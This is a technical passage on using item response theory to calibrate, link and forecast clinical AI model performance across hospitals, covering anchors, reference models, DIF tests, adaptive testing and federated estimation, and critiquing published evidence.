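Calibration gives every item a difficulty, on a scale where zero is the average ability of the AI models in the matrix. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the zero has no meaning outside that matrix. If two hospitals calibrate separately with different AI models, a difficulty of +1 at one may not equal +1 at the other. A hospital with private cases also has to find enough past answers.

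Items that every past AI model got right are hard to handle because their best-fitting difficulty is minus infinity. Truong and colleagues removed items with identical responses, along with items that fewer than 30 AI models had answered. This does little harm when comparing abilities. But if a third of a hospital's cases are so routine that every AI model gets them right, a forecast based only on the remaining cases will be too low. A prior distribution that pulls extreme difficulties towards the average allows those cases to be kept, but makes them look somewhat harder than they are.

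### Scoring a new AI model

To score a new AI model, the analyst keeps the difficulties fixed and looks for the ability that makes its answers most probable:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\sum_j\big[y_j\log\sigma(\theta-z_j)+(1-y_j)\log(1-\sigma(\theta-z_j))\big].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sum_j y_j=\sum_j\sigma(\hat\theta-z_j).$$

The estimate is therefore the ability at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. If all the cases have the same difficulty $z$ and the AI model gets a share $p$ of them right, this simplifies to

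$$\hat\theta=z+\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

That is −1 + 1.99 = 0.99 for $f$ at hospital A, 1 + 0 = 1.00 for $f$ at B, and 1 + 0.49 = 1.49 for $g$ at B. The standard error is $1/\sqrt{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}$, where $p_j$ is the estimated probability of a correct answer to item $j$.

| Test | Correct out of 100 | Estimated ability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ at A | 88 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| $f$ at B | 50 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
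| $g$ at B | 62 | 1.49 | 0.21 |

The method gives almost the same ability estimate for $f$ from two very different scores. It also estimates a higher ability for $g$, but 100 cases at each hospital are too few to be confident in that ranking. The difference between $f$ at A and $g$ at B is 0.50 with a standard error of 0.37, so the weaker AI model would get the higher estimate in about 9% of such comparisons. Detecting the difference four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 430 cases at each hospital, even if the difficulties were known perfectly.

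An AI model that gets every case right has an infinite estimated ability. A prior also solves this problem, but it makes the estimate depend slightly on the test again. With a standard normal prior, the most probable ability for $f$ is 0.91 from A's cases and 0.96 from B's, because A's cases provide less information, so the prior has more influence.

### Carrying a result to a new site

Once the analyst has an ability for $f$ and difficulties for B's cases, the expected score at B is the average of the predicted probabilities:

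$$\hat S_B(f)=\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{j\in B}\sigma(\hat\theta_f-z_j),$$

where $n_B$ is the number of cases. Exam researchers have used this quantity for decades. They call it the true score, the average a test taker would get over many hypothetical attempts, and Baker and Kim (2017), in *The Test Characteristic Curve*, devote a chapter to its relation to ability.

In the example, A's test of $f$ gives a forecast of 50% at B before B has run $f$ on any patient. The claim that IRT-based evaluation can generalise from one hospital to another relies on this calculation.

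The forecast is less precise than A's own result. With a standard error of 0.31, the 95% interval for $f$'s ability runs from about 0.4 to 1.6, which corresponds to a score at B of 35% to 65%. Marking 100 of B's cases would give an interval of about 40% to 60%. B could match the precision of the forecast from A's 100 easy cases by marking about 42 of its own, without relying on item response theory.

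A hospital's average case difficulty isn't enough to predict a model's score with the formula. Suppose half of hospital C's cases have difficulty −1 and the other half +3, so the average is +1, as at B. AI model $g$ would score 62% at B but only 55% at C.

If B has already marked some of its cases, it can use the real marks for those and predictions for the rest. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) does this to estimate a language model's score on a long benchmark from a small subset. Its estimator has little bias if the measurement model describes the data reasonably well. To guard against a poor fit, the final version combines this estimator with a second estimate of the score.

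### What the forecast requires

The forecast depends on having the right difficulties. If every difficulty at B is 0.5 too low, the forecast for $f$ rises from 50% to 62%, and marking more cases at A won't reveal the error.

A single ability also has to apply to all the items. Under the Rasch model, the more able AI model is more likely to get any given case right, so it should rank higher at every hospital. The Rasch model therefore assumes that rankings transfer between hospitals, and fitting it doesn't test whether they do.

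AI models X and Y from the case-mix example break this assumption. The difference in difficulty between easy and hard cases is 2.5 logits for X (95% right on easy cases, 60% on hard ones) but 1.4 for Y (90% and 70%). If calibration produces a compromise, with easy cases at −0.97 and hard ones at +0.97, then abilities estimated from A's mix of cases give forecasts at B of 75% for X and 71% for Y. Their true scores at B are 70.5% and 76%, so a hospital relying on the forecast would choose the wrong product.

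With risk predictors, the choice of alert threshold alone can break the assumption. Lowering the threshold makes a predictor right about more patients who have the condition and wrong about more who don't. Different cases are therefore hard for two copies of the same predictor with different thresholds, so a single difficulty rating for each case can't fit both copies.

The last requirement is that each item has the same difficulty for every AI model. Psychometricians call a violation differential item functioning (DIF), which means that an item is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. Hospital A's cases may be easier for an AI model trained on A's notes than its ability would suggest, because it has learned A's abbreviations. Its estimated ability will then be too high, and so will the forecast for hospital B. Hasheminasab and colleagues found that GatorTron's F1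 fell on Pakistani notes while GPT-3.5's rose, which looks like a case of DIF.

The assumption is even stronger when the question difficulties come from people's answers. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 38 language models on 2,815 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese medical exam, using difficulties based on the answers of more than 40,000 medical students. The researchers checked that one ability explained most of the pattern in the students' answers, but that doesn't show that the questions that are hard for students are also hard for language models. They acknowledge that a language model may get complex questions right and still miss basic ones that matter for safety, and treat its ability as an index of performance on this set of questions, not as clinical skill.

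Weak evidence suggests that individual AI models depart from the usual order of difficulty. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 71 language models on medical exam questions and found that some did worse on easier questions than on harder ones. One scored 9.6% on easy questions and 13.7% on medium ones. Those percentages match 5 correct answers out of 52 and 7 out of 51, a difference that chance could easily produce.

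A more direct check is possible with language models, though not with people, who remember the questions. An analyst can give a language model the same case many times in separate sessions, with random sampling switched on, and estimate its probability of answering correctly. Under the Rasch model, the difference in log-odds between two language models must be the same on every case. For $f$ and $g$, it is always 0.5 in favour of $g$. For X and Y, it would be 0.75 in favour of X on easy cases and 0.44 in favour of Y on hard ones, so the check would show that the Rasch model doesn't fit them. The check doesn't work for a risk predictor that always gives the same output for the same case.

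### Extra parameters and several abilities

The two-parameter model gives each item a discrimination $a_j$, which sets how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. The three-parameter model adds a guessing parameter $g_j$, the chance that a very weak test taker is right anyway:

$$P(y_{ij}=1)=g_j+(1-g_j)\,\sigma(a_j(\theta_i-z_j)).$$

Setting $g_j=0$ gives the two-parameter model, and setting $a_j=1$ as well gives the Rasch model. When the discrimination $a_j$ varies between items, two AI models that get the same number of items right can have different estimated abilities, because a correct answer to a highly discriminating item counts for more.

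Guessing matters when exam results are used to predict how an AI model will perform in hospital work. On a question with four options, $g_j$ is about 0.25. A model whose ability is 2 logits below the difficulty gets 34% of such questions right, compared with 12% if guessing were impossible. A calibration that ignores guessing will underestimate the questions' difficulty or overestimate the model's ability. The error shows up when the task changes to writing free text, where lucky guesses are rare.

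Estimating more parameters also takes more data. Truong and colleagues found that the two- and three-parameter models predicted answers no better than the Rasch model, probably because there were too few AI models to estimate the extra parameters well.

Neither extension helps with X and Y. As long as discriminations are positive, the more able AI model still has the better chance on every item. To represent a reversal, the measurement model needs several abilities:

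$$P(y_{ij}=1)=\sigma(a_{j1}\theta_{i1}+a_{j2}\theta_{i2}+\dots-b_j).$$

Each $a_{jk}$ is the weight of ability $k$ on item $j$, and $b_j$ serves as the item's difficulty. According to *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), *tinyBenchmarks* uses a measurement model of this type. A model of this type with one ability for easy cases and another for hard ones can reproduce the scores of X and Y exactly.

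The drawback is that A's test has to measure every ability that matters at B. Hard cases make up 70% of the cases at B but only 20 of the 100 at A, so A's estimate of 60% for X on hard cases has a margin of error of about 21 points.

Luo and colleagues tried to estimate several abilities at once from 1,100 questions on 11 medical topics, but the estimates were unstable with only 71 language models, so they fitted a separate two-parameter statistical model to each topic. Kimi-K2, which ranked 12th overall, had an estimated ability of 2.04 in communication skills, compared with 1.05 for GPT-5, which ranked first. Some of that gap may be noise, because only 31 of the 100 communication questions had passed a check for whether they measured the same thing as the others. Even so, a hospital buying an AI model to talk to patients would have reason to consider communication scores as well as the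 overall ranking.

Another extension, the many-facet Rasch model, adds other influences on the mark. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) cites studies that use it to check how severe and how consistent language models are as markers. If marker $k$ has severity $c_k$, the probability becomes $\sigma(\theta_i-z_j-c_k)$. This could keep a strict reference standard at hospital B from lowering the estimate of the AI model's ability. But if only B's staff mark B's cases, the data determine only the sum $z_j+c_k$, so nobody can tell hard cases from strict marking. To separate the two, staff at both hospitals would have to mark some of the same answers.

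### Choosing cases adaptively

A hospital that pays clinicians to mark cases would like to get by with fewer of them. Fisher information measures how much an item contributes to the estimate of ability. In the Rasch model it is

$$I_j(\theta)=p_j(1-p_j),$$

which is largest, at 0.25, when the AI model has an even chance of being right. The sum over items determines the standard error, $1/\sqrt{\sum_j I_j}$. For $f$, each of A's cases contributes 0.105 and each of B's 0.25. Getting the standard error down to 0.3 would take 106 cases like A's but only 45 like B's.

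Computerised adaptive testing, which the GRE and GMAT exams have used for years, applies this one item at a time. The program estimates ability from the answers so far, picks the unused item that is most informative at that estimate, marks the answer and updates the estimate. It stops when the standard error is small enough. Early estimates may be far off, and Chang and Ying warn in *A Global Information Approach to Computerized Adaptive Testing* that the most informative item for the wrong ability can be a poor choice. They propose selecting the first items by a measure that covers a wider range of abilities.

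Zheng and colleagues' adaptive test shows how raw scores can mislead when AI models answer different questions. OpenAI's o1-mini got 88% of its questions right and gpt-oss-120b got 80%, but their estimated abilities were 1.43 and 1.97, respectively. On the full set of 2,815 questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 86% and o1-mini scored 83%, which matches the order of their estimated abilities.

The adaptive test used 37 questions on average, 1.3% of the full set, with a target standard error of about 0.3. Most of that reduction comes from accepting a less precise estimate. In the researchers' simulation, reaching a similar standard error took 58 adaptively chosen questions or 89 random ones, so choosing questions adaptively reduced the number needed by about a third. The researchers also report that the short test ranked all 38 language models in exactly the same order as the full set did. This is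 hard to explain, because five of the models had abilities between 0.93 and 0.98 on the full set, and with a standard error of 0.3, some of them should have swapped places by chance.

The strongest AI models needed the longest tests. OpenAI's o1 answered 73 questions, while language models near the middle of the scale needed about 23. The hardest question had a difficulty of 1.44, well below o1's ability of more than 2, so every question was too easy to reveal much about o1's ability. Today's AI models are even stronger and would need harder questions.

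Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, report a larger reduction in test length on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, where 31 of 4,985 questions were enough for 95% reliability. Reliability depends on how large the error in the estimates is relative to the spread of abilities among the test takers, so it can be high even when each estimate is rough. Under the Rasch model, the standard error with 31 questions is at least 0.36. At that error, the forecast for $f$ at hospital B would run from 33% to 67%. That precision may be enough to sort AI models of very different abilities, but a hospital choosing between two good ones would need more cases.

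For adaptive testing, the hospital also needs to know how difficult each case is before anyone marks the new AI model's answers. Because the program picks cases for their information, they aren't a representative sample of the hospital's patients. If the hospital has enough cases of the right difficulty, the share the AI model gets right tends towards 50%, however good the model is. To estimate the model's score on ordinary patients, the hospital has to put the estimated ability into the formula for $\hat S_B(f)$, with difficulties for a representative set of cases.

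## Putting two hospitals' tests on one scale

Suppose hospital A has tested ten AI models on its own cases, with an average score of 80%, and hospital B has tested ten different AI models on its own cases, with an average of 60%. Either B's cases are harder or the AI models tested at B are weaker, and the marks can't show which. The Rasch scale has no fixed zero, so an analyst can add any constant $c$ to the abilities of B's AI models and to the difficulties of B's cases:

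$$\sigma\big((\theta_i+c)-(z_j+c)\big)=\sigma(\theta_i-z_j).$$

Every mark at B is as probable as before, and nothing at A has changed. One choice of $c$ makes the two groups of AI models equally able and B's cases about 1 logit harder, while another makes the cases equally hard and B's AI models about 1 logit weaker. Marking more cases doesn't help us choose between these explanations, because both predict the same marks.

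*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) handles the same problem in public benchmarks by fixing one benchmark's difficulty at zero. That was enough because many AI models had been tested on several of the benchmarks, which connected all the results. Two hospitals with nothing in common have separate scales, so fixing the zero point for hospital A does not fix it for hospital B.

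This is easy to overlook because the usual calibration software produces a result anyway. The software assumes that abilities follow a standard normal curve at each hospital, so it treats the two hospitals' AI models as equally able on average. If B had tested only weak models, the software would make B's cases look harder than they are.

### Shared anchor items

The two hospitals can connect their scales by including some of the same items, called anchors, in their tests. If A's AI models and B's do equally well on 200 shared questions, they are about equally able, so the gap on the private cases comes from the cases. *Approaches to protocol standardization and data harmonization in the ECHO-wide cohort study* describes how researchers on a large US child health project use this design for depression questionnaires, which often have some questions in common. The shared questions define a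 common scale, and the analysts place the remaining questions on it.

Anchors have to be hard enough to tell AI models apart. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which compares AI models from different years, accepts a benchmark as an anchor only if it links older and newer AI models and still separates the newer ones. Ten benchmarks qualified. The paper fits the anchors first, then holds them fixed so that a few results on a new benchmark can't distort the scale.

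Public exam questions are the obvious anchors for hospitals, but developers may have trained their AI models on them. If that inflates the anchor scores of A's models, the link will overstate their ability and make A's private cases look harder than they are. Exam questions may also require different skills from hospital notes. Two groups of models could do equally well on exams but differ in how well they read a messy discharge summary, and the link would then mistake that difference in skill for a difference in how hard the summaries are. De-identified patient records are closer to hospital notes, so they would make better anchors as long as the models hadn't trained on them.

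### Shared reference AI models

The hospitals can also run the same AI models on their different cases. Exam researchers call this design common-person equating, according to *Dual Optimal* (2026), which puts several ratings of language models on one scale. The design is awkward with people, who get tired during a second exam and may remember things from the first. If an AI model has downloadable weights, each hospital can run an identical copy with identical settings. Neither copy learns anything from the other's cases, and no patient record leaves its hospital.

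Ho and colleagues linked 38 benchmarks this way, using 1,324 scores from 179 AI models. They had results for only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and they left out AI models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. A single widely tested AI model can link many tests. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), GPT-4o has results on 17 tests from 2024 to 2026, which helps link the older tests to the newer ones.

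#### A worked example

Suppose all cases within a hospital are equally hard. An AI model's log-odds of being right, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, then equal its ability minus the difficulty of that hospital's cases. Subtracting its log-odds at B from its log-odds at A cancels the ability and leaves $z_B-z_A$, which is how much harder B's cases are than A's.

| Reference AI model | Log-odds at A | Log-odds at B | Loss |
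|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 (88%) | 1.0 (73%) | 1.0 |
| Second | 1.5 (82%) | 0.6 (65%) | 0.9 |
| Third | 1.0 (73%) | −0.1 (48%) | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 1.8 (86%) | −0.7 (33%) | 2.5 |

The first three fall by 1.0 on average, so B's cases are about 1.0 harder. In percentage points, the same three fall by 15, 17 and 26, which looks much less consistent.

Suppose a product tested only at A scores 77% (log-odds of 1.2). Its predicted score at B is 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2 in log-odds, or 55%. A rival tested only at B, where it scores 62%, would be expected to score 82% at A. The rival is better, although its published score is 15 points lower.

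With 100 cases at each hospital, the standard error of the average loss is about 0.2, so B's cases could be from 0.6 to 1.4 harder. That widens the 55% forecast to a range of 45% to 65%, before counting the error in the product's own score at A. A third hospital that shares reference AI models only with B could be placed on the scale through B, but the errors of the two links would add up. Real cases vary in difficulty, so simple subtraction doesn't work for them. The analyst instead fits one Rasch model to both hospitals' marks, with a single ability for each reference AI model.

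The fourth AI model breaks the pattern. Including it would raise the average loss to 1.4, although the median, 1.05, would hardly move. With 100 cases per hospital, its loss is nearly four standard errors larger than the others', so chance is an unlikely explanation. There are several better ones:

- Its developers trained it on A's records, or A's test cases got into its training data.
- A's staff wrote their reference answers with its drafts in front of them.
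- B's software cut off long notes, or B ran a different version. Truong and colleagues estimated the abilities of four versions of GPT-3.5 on one safety benchmark and got values from −0.63 to 0.99.
- B's notes need something it is bad at, such as a second language. Ho and colleagues found this kind of specialisation by developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that uses images.

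The marks can't separate these explanations, so somebody has to look at the training history, the settings and the wrong answers.

The link can be wrong even when the other three agree. If all three handle B's abbreviations badly, or B's staff mark strictly, all three scores will drop by about the same amount, and the link will include that drop in its estimate of how difficult B's test is. A product trained on B's notes wouldn't lose points to the abbreviations, so a forecast for it would be too low. The reference AI models should therefore come from several developers and include the kind of product the hospital plans to buy.

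### Difficulty predicted from the text

A third approach needs neither shared cases nor shared AI models. It predicts how hard a case is from its text. Truong and colleagues call their version amortised calibration, because the expensive part, collecting many AI models' answers, happens only for the questions that train the predictor. They put a short description of the dataset in front of each question and use a language model, Llama-3-8B, to turn the text into an embedding $e_j$, a list of 4,096 numbers. The difficulty is a weighted sum of those numbers:

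$$z_j = w^\top e_j + b.$$

The training objective is the same as in ordinary calibration, but expectation-maximisation adjusts one set of weights $w$ instead of a separate difficulty for every question. Truong and colleagues fitted one predictor for each of their 22 datasets and another for all of them together. They measured how well the fitted probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC, and report that it was close to that of ordinary calibration on both training and test data. The correlations between estimated abilities and average scores were also close to those from ordinary calibration. Embeddings from another language model gave similar results.

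These measures don't show whether the predictor makes all of one hospital's cases look too easy or too hard, an error that would bias the link between hospitals. If it made every case at B look 1 logit too easy, the order of the predictions within B would stay the same, and so would the AUROC and the correlations, but forecasts for B would be far too high.

The tests also held out questions or AI models, not whole datasets. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, ran that harder test on 11 collections of questions from the same data, training a predictor on one collection and applying it to another. The predictor could still rank AI models on a given question to some extent. But when it ranked questions by difficulty for a given AI model, the 90th-percentile AUROC across AI models was mostly close to 0.5, which is chance, so the result was no better for about nine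 in ten models. A predictor trained on all 22 datasets, rather than on a single collection, might transfer better. Still, hospital notes differ from exam questions at least as much as many of these collections differ from each other.

In their later roadmap for measuring AI, Truong and colleagues call predicting the difficulty of new items "emerging". In their best example, school reading questions, predicted and measured difficulties correlated at 0.77, which leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained. They say nobody has tested such predictions on open-ended answers or multi-step reasoning, which make up much of the work with hospital notes. Random errors in predicted difficulty would average out over a few hundred notes, but an error shared by all of a hospital's notes would not.

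A case's difficulty depends partly on things outside its text, such as which definition of sepsis the hospital uses to mark the answer. The note's embedding is the same whichever definition is used. Truong and colleagues also suggest, but haven't tested, that questions are hard when they are unlike the text an AI model learned from. If so, private notes full of local shorthand could be harder than a predictor trained on public questions would estimate.

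A predictor trained on public questions therefore can't set the scale for a new hospital. It could be more useful after reference AI models have answered a sample of B's notes. B could then retrain the predictor on that sample, inside its own network, and use it to estimate the difficulty of the remaining notes.

### Measurement invariance and differential item functioning

All three links assume measurement invariance, which means that AI models of equal ability have the same chance of a correct answer whatever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the formal definition. For right-or-wrong marks it requires

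$$P(y_{ij}=1\mid\theta_i,\text{group}) = P(y_{ij}=1\mid\theta_i)$$

for every item, ability and group. An item that violates this has DIF, which is uniform if the item is harder for one group by the same number of logits at every ability, and non-uniform if the gap depends on ability.

Two groups can differ in average score without differential item functioning (DIF). In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), closed AI models passed 78% of a safety benchmark's items and open-weight models passed 51%. The closed models could simply be better at the task, so the study matches models on ability before comparing the groups item by item.

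A hospital might want to know whether some of its cases favour AI models trained on its own records. An anchor-based test takes four steps:

1. Estimate every item's difficulty twice, once from each group's marks.
2. Choose anchors that should be equally hard for both groups, and let $c$ be the average difference between their two difficulty estimates.
3. For every other item, subtract $c$ from the difference and divide by the standard error:

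$$t_j=\frac{\hat z_j^{(1)}-\hat z_j^{(2)}-c}{\sqrt{\text{SE}_{j1}^2+\text{SE}_{j2}^2}}.$$

4. Flag the items with large positive or negative values, after allowing for the number of tests.

Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021) call this the item-wise Wald test in *Anchor Point Selection*. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used a similar procedure in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* to compare translated questions with the English originals. Their anchors were the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. They also kept the expected share of flags that were false to 5%. Without that kind of correction, a hospital testing 500 unaffected cases at the usual 5% level would flag about 25 of them.

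The test needs far more AI models than most hospitals will have. Suppose a case has a difficulty of 1.1 for outside AI models and 0.1 for locally trained ones, and the anchors differ by 0.2. The corrected difference is 0.8, which is a large effect. But with 40 AI models in each group, each with about a 70% chance of being right, the standard error is about 0.5 and the result isn't significant. Detecting the effect four times out of five would take nearly 120 models in each group. The safety study could compare only 21 AI models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic. A hospital would do better to test similar cases as a bundle, such as all the summaries written on one template. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) describes a method for this called SIBTEST. With 20 cases in the bundle and independent errors, the standard error would fall to about 0.1.

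#### Choosing the anchors

The choice of anchors can change which items look faulty. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items whose group differences are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, so the first three are sound. If the analyst picks the fifth as the anchor, the differences become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0. The first three items now look faulty and the fifth looks sound, while one group's estimated average ability has risen by 0.8. Both versions fit the marks equally well.

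Reference AI models pose the same problem. If the analyst in the worked example trusted only the fourth model, they would conclude that B's cases were 2.5 harder and that the other three models had gained between 1.4 and 1.6 at B. From the marks, the analyst can tell only that the fourth model lost about 1.5 more than the others.

Most methods get around this problem by assuming that most items have no DIF. Taking the median difference is one example. Strobl and colleagues use the Gini index, a measure of inequality from economics, to find the shift that concentrates nearly all the DIF in a few items. They add that with real data nobody can check whether the anchors were the right ones. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) reports that nearly all the items in an exam appeared to have DIF with one anchor, but only three differed substantially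 with another.

The assumption is less likely to hold as more hospitals join. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025), on international school tests, warns that there may be no item that works the same way in every country. An AI benchmark shared by 50 hospitals could have the same problem.

No test that uses only hospital A's cases can detect an advantage that applies to all of them. If training on A's records makes every case at A 0.8 logits easier for an AI model, no case stands out, and the model looks 0.8 logits more able. Only anchors from outside A, or a result at another hospital, can reveal the advantage.

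### Patient questionnaires as a precedent

Medical researchers have used the common-person design for years to convert scores between symptom questionnaires. The patients serve as the reference AI models do, because each one answers both questionnaires. Researchers usually convert to PROMIS, a set of scales funded by the US National Institutes of Health on which the general population averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The analyst holds the PROMIS items at their published difficulties, estimates the difficulties of the other questionnaire's items on the same scale, and publishes a conversion table called a crosswalk. *Establishing a common metric for patient-reported outcomes in cancer patients* found that a symptom rating of 0 out of 10 generally corresponds to about 38 on PROMIS, and a rating of 10 to about 73. *Cross-Sectional Reference Data From 29 European Countries* lists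 six depression questionnaires that researchers have put on the PROMIS scale.

These links seem to hold fairly well when the population changes. In *Can a linking crosswalk table be applied to a different population?*, Tang, Schalet and colleagues (2022) checked a depression crosswalk based on 2,009 men who have sex with men, who were mostly white and 35 years old on average. They compared it with a new one based on 448 such men who were mostly Hispanic or Black and 22 on average. The two tables never differed by more than three points, even though ten of the 24 difficulty thresholds differed. But the researchers had first dropped five of 23 PROMIS items because of differential item functioning (DIF), a step that is much harder with a handful of AI models.

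Brinker, Nolte and colleagues tested a crosswalk between two physical function questionnaires on 619 patients at three clinics in Berlin (*Comparing Approaches to Link SF-36 PF-10 Scores to PROMIS Physical Function*, 2025). The average converted score was within about 1 point of the average measured directly. For individual patients, the typical error was 3.4 points, a third of a standard deviation, partly because both questionnaires are imprecise. Similarly, a link between two hospitals' tests can be right on average across many AI models but wrong for the one a hospital is buying.

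Errors also seem to grow when the two tests differ in kind. A study in *Abstracts Presented at the 32nd Annual Conference* of the International Society for Quality of Life Research linked PROMIS to a test in which patients carry out physical tasks, with a typical error of 5.1 points. Linking exam questions to work on hospital notes is probably closer to that kind of linking than to linking two questionnaires.

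### Sharing marks without records

To link their tests through reference AI models, hospitals need to share only a table of marks. Each row has a random code for the case, the exact version and settings of the AI model, and a mark of 1 or 0. The table contains no notes, diagnoses or dates. The codes have to match across hospitals only for anchor items, which both hospitals already hold. If the cases are equally hard, as the worked example assumes, the hospitals could share just the number of cases and each AI model's total, but totals can't show DIF.

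Marks can still reveal information about patients. A code based on the record number or the order of admission could be traced back to the patient. The marks themselves can also identify someone, because twenty reference AI models can produce about a million patterns of right and wrong answers. An insurer with a copy of a patient's note could run the same AI models on it and look for a matching row. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, a match would show that the patient was in the test and which answer the hospital considered correct.

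*Federated Item Response Models* (Zhou, Luo and Ji, 2025) introduces FedIRT, a method for estimating the difficulty of test items across schools without sharing individual students' marks. A central server sends every school the current difficulty estimates. Each school calculates how the estimates should change to better fit its own students' answers and returns only totals across those students. The server adds up the schools' totals, updates the estimates and repeats the process until they settle. In simulations, the results matched those from pooled data. Averaging the schools' separate estimates was much less accurate, partly because it never put the schools on a common scale. Its squared errors were often 10 to 100 times as large when schools had 50 students.

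Totals can also leak information, so a second version limits any one student's influence, combines the schools' totals so that the server gets only their sum, and adds random noise. This mathematically limits what anyone could learn about a student's whole set of answers. The noise made the estimates noticeably worse with 50 students per school but made little difference with 300.

FedIRT assumes that every school gives the same items to different students, whereas hospitals would give different cases to the same AI models. These roles can be swapped in the Rasch formula because $\theta-z=(-z)-(-\theta)$. Each private case then takes the place of a student, and each reference AI model that of an item. FedIRT also estimates an average effect for each school. After the swap, this effect is the average easiness of a hospital's cases, which is the quantity the link needs. Zhou and colleagues'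 simulations with 10 items and 300 students per school would correspond to 10 reference AI models and 300 cases per hospital.

Nobody appears to have tried the swapped version on hospital data, and it would need two changes. The first is for the hospital to limit the combined influence of each patient's cases. The privacy bound would cover only one case, so a patient who contributed five would otherwise get weaker protection. The second is to check each site's contribution for DIF before the final update, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, because pooling can hide an AI model that behaves differently at one site, like the fourth in the worked example.

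## What tests of item response theory show about transfer

To test the claim about hospitals directly, researchers would first run a set of AI models on cases from hospitals A and B to estimate how hard the cases are. They would then estimate the abilities of other AI models from A's cases alone, predict those models' scores at B, and compare the predictions with the actual scores. No published study appears to have done this. Dai and colleagues' study in Taiwan comes close because all nine of its AI models coded records from both hospitals, but nine models are too few to estimate difficulty well.

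The evidence therefore comes from public benchmarks. Some of those tests resemble a move between hospitals much more than others do.

### Predicting the answers to fifty other questions

Truong and colleagues collected the answers of 172 language models to 217,268 questions from 22 datasets, though not every model answered every question. For MedQA, the medical exam dataset, their data covered 80 models and 2,000 questions.

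For each dataset, Truong and colleagues picked an AI model at random and drew two separate sets of 50 questions. They scored the model on one set, both as a plain average and as a Rasch ability, and used each score to predict which questions in the other set it would get right. The AUROC, which here is the probability that a question the model got right had a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong, was 0.78 for the Rasch ability and 0.50 for the average. Just before their sentence about hospitals, they conclude that the average is "highly sensitive to the specific subset sampled" and that the Rasch score generalises.

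The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the average always gets an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose an AI model gets 35 of the first 50 questions right. The average then predicts a 70% chance of a right answer for every question in the second set. If the AI model also gets 35 of those right, the forecast of its score is perfect. But because every question has the same prediction, each pair of a right and a wrong answer is a tie. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.5.

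The 0.78 figure has a related problem. When the Rasch model predicts one AI model's answers, the order of the predictions depends only on the difficulties of the questions, because the AI model's ability moves all the predictions up or down together.

| Question difficulty | Predicted chance, ability 0.85 | Predicted chance, ability −3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 86% | 12% |
| 0 | 70% | 5% |
| 1 | 46% | 2% |

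Both columns put the questions in the same order, so they have the same AUROC, even though one of them would badly underestimate a good AI model. The 0.78 therefore shows that questions that were hard for other AI models were also hard for this one. It does not show whether an ability estimated on one set of questions holds on another, which is what a hospital needs to know.

A fairer comparison would measure how far each forecast of the second score was from the actual score. For an AI model that gets about 70% right, its average on 50 random questions typically differs from its score on 50 others by about 9 percentage points. If the questions' difficulties vary enough to produce an AUROC of 0.78, and the analyst knows them exactly, the Rasch forecast would be off by about 8 points. The advantage is small because two random sets from one dataset are about equally hard.

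The spread of 0.07 that Truong and colleagues report around both figures is also odd. They attribute it to the random choice of AI models and questions (10 AI models with 10 pairs of sets each, in 100 bootstrap repetitions). But a constant prediction has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for every AI model and every pair of sets, so the average score should have no spread. Pooling the answers of several AI models would create one, but it would also raise the mean above 0.5, since AI models with higher averages get more questions right. The software may instead have broken ties arbitrarily, which would give a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.08 or 0.09.

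Leakage may also have inflated the AUROC. Truong and colleagues say that they left the tested AI model out of the calibration in a later experiment, but they don't mention doing so in this one. If the calibration data included the model's answers, those answers helped set the question difficulties that were then used to predict them. With 80 AI models and questions of identical difficulty, that alone would raise the AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.56. Real questions differ a lot in difficulty, so any inflation here is probably closer to 0.01.

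### Easy and hard sets of questions

The later experiment is much better evidence. For each dataset, Truong and colleagues built 50 easy and 50 hard sets of 100 questions and used them to score one AI model left out of the calibration. They converted its average scores to log-odds so that they could be compared with Rasch abilities. In the three datasets they plot, the average scores form two clusters, one from the easy sets and one from the hard sets. Neither cluster includes the model's value on the whole dataset, but the distribution of Rasch abilities does.

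So item response theory can correct for a difference in difficulty when other AI models have already answered the same questions. This would apply to two hospitals that draw different mixes of cases from one calibrated pool. But the question sets in these tests all came from the same benchmarks, with the same question writers, format and marking rules, so only the mix of questions changed. Hospitals also differ in their records and in what they count as a correct answer.

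The test was also easy to pass. Truong and colleagues call a method reliable on a dataset if the distribution of its estimates includes the whole-dataset value, so even a very imprecise method could qualify. A hospital would instead want to know the method's typical error in percentage points.

Truong and colleagues ran another experiment, on the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, with nearly the design described at the start of this section but with sets of questions in place of hospitals. They had a language model write 1,000 new questions in the style of the benchmark. They calibrated the old and new questions together on the answers of 27 AI models, then estimated the abilities of eight other AI models from each set. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.81. That is encouraging, but with eight AI models the 95% interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.96. The new questions also imitated the old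 ones, so ability estimates should transfer to them more easily than to another hospital's notes.

### One ability or several

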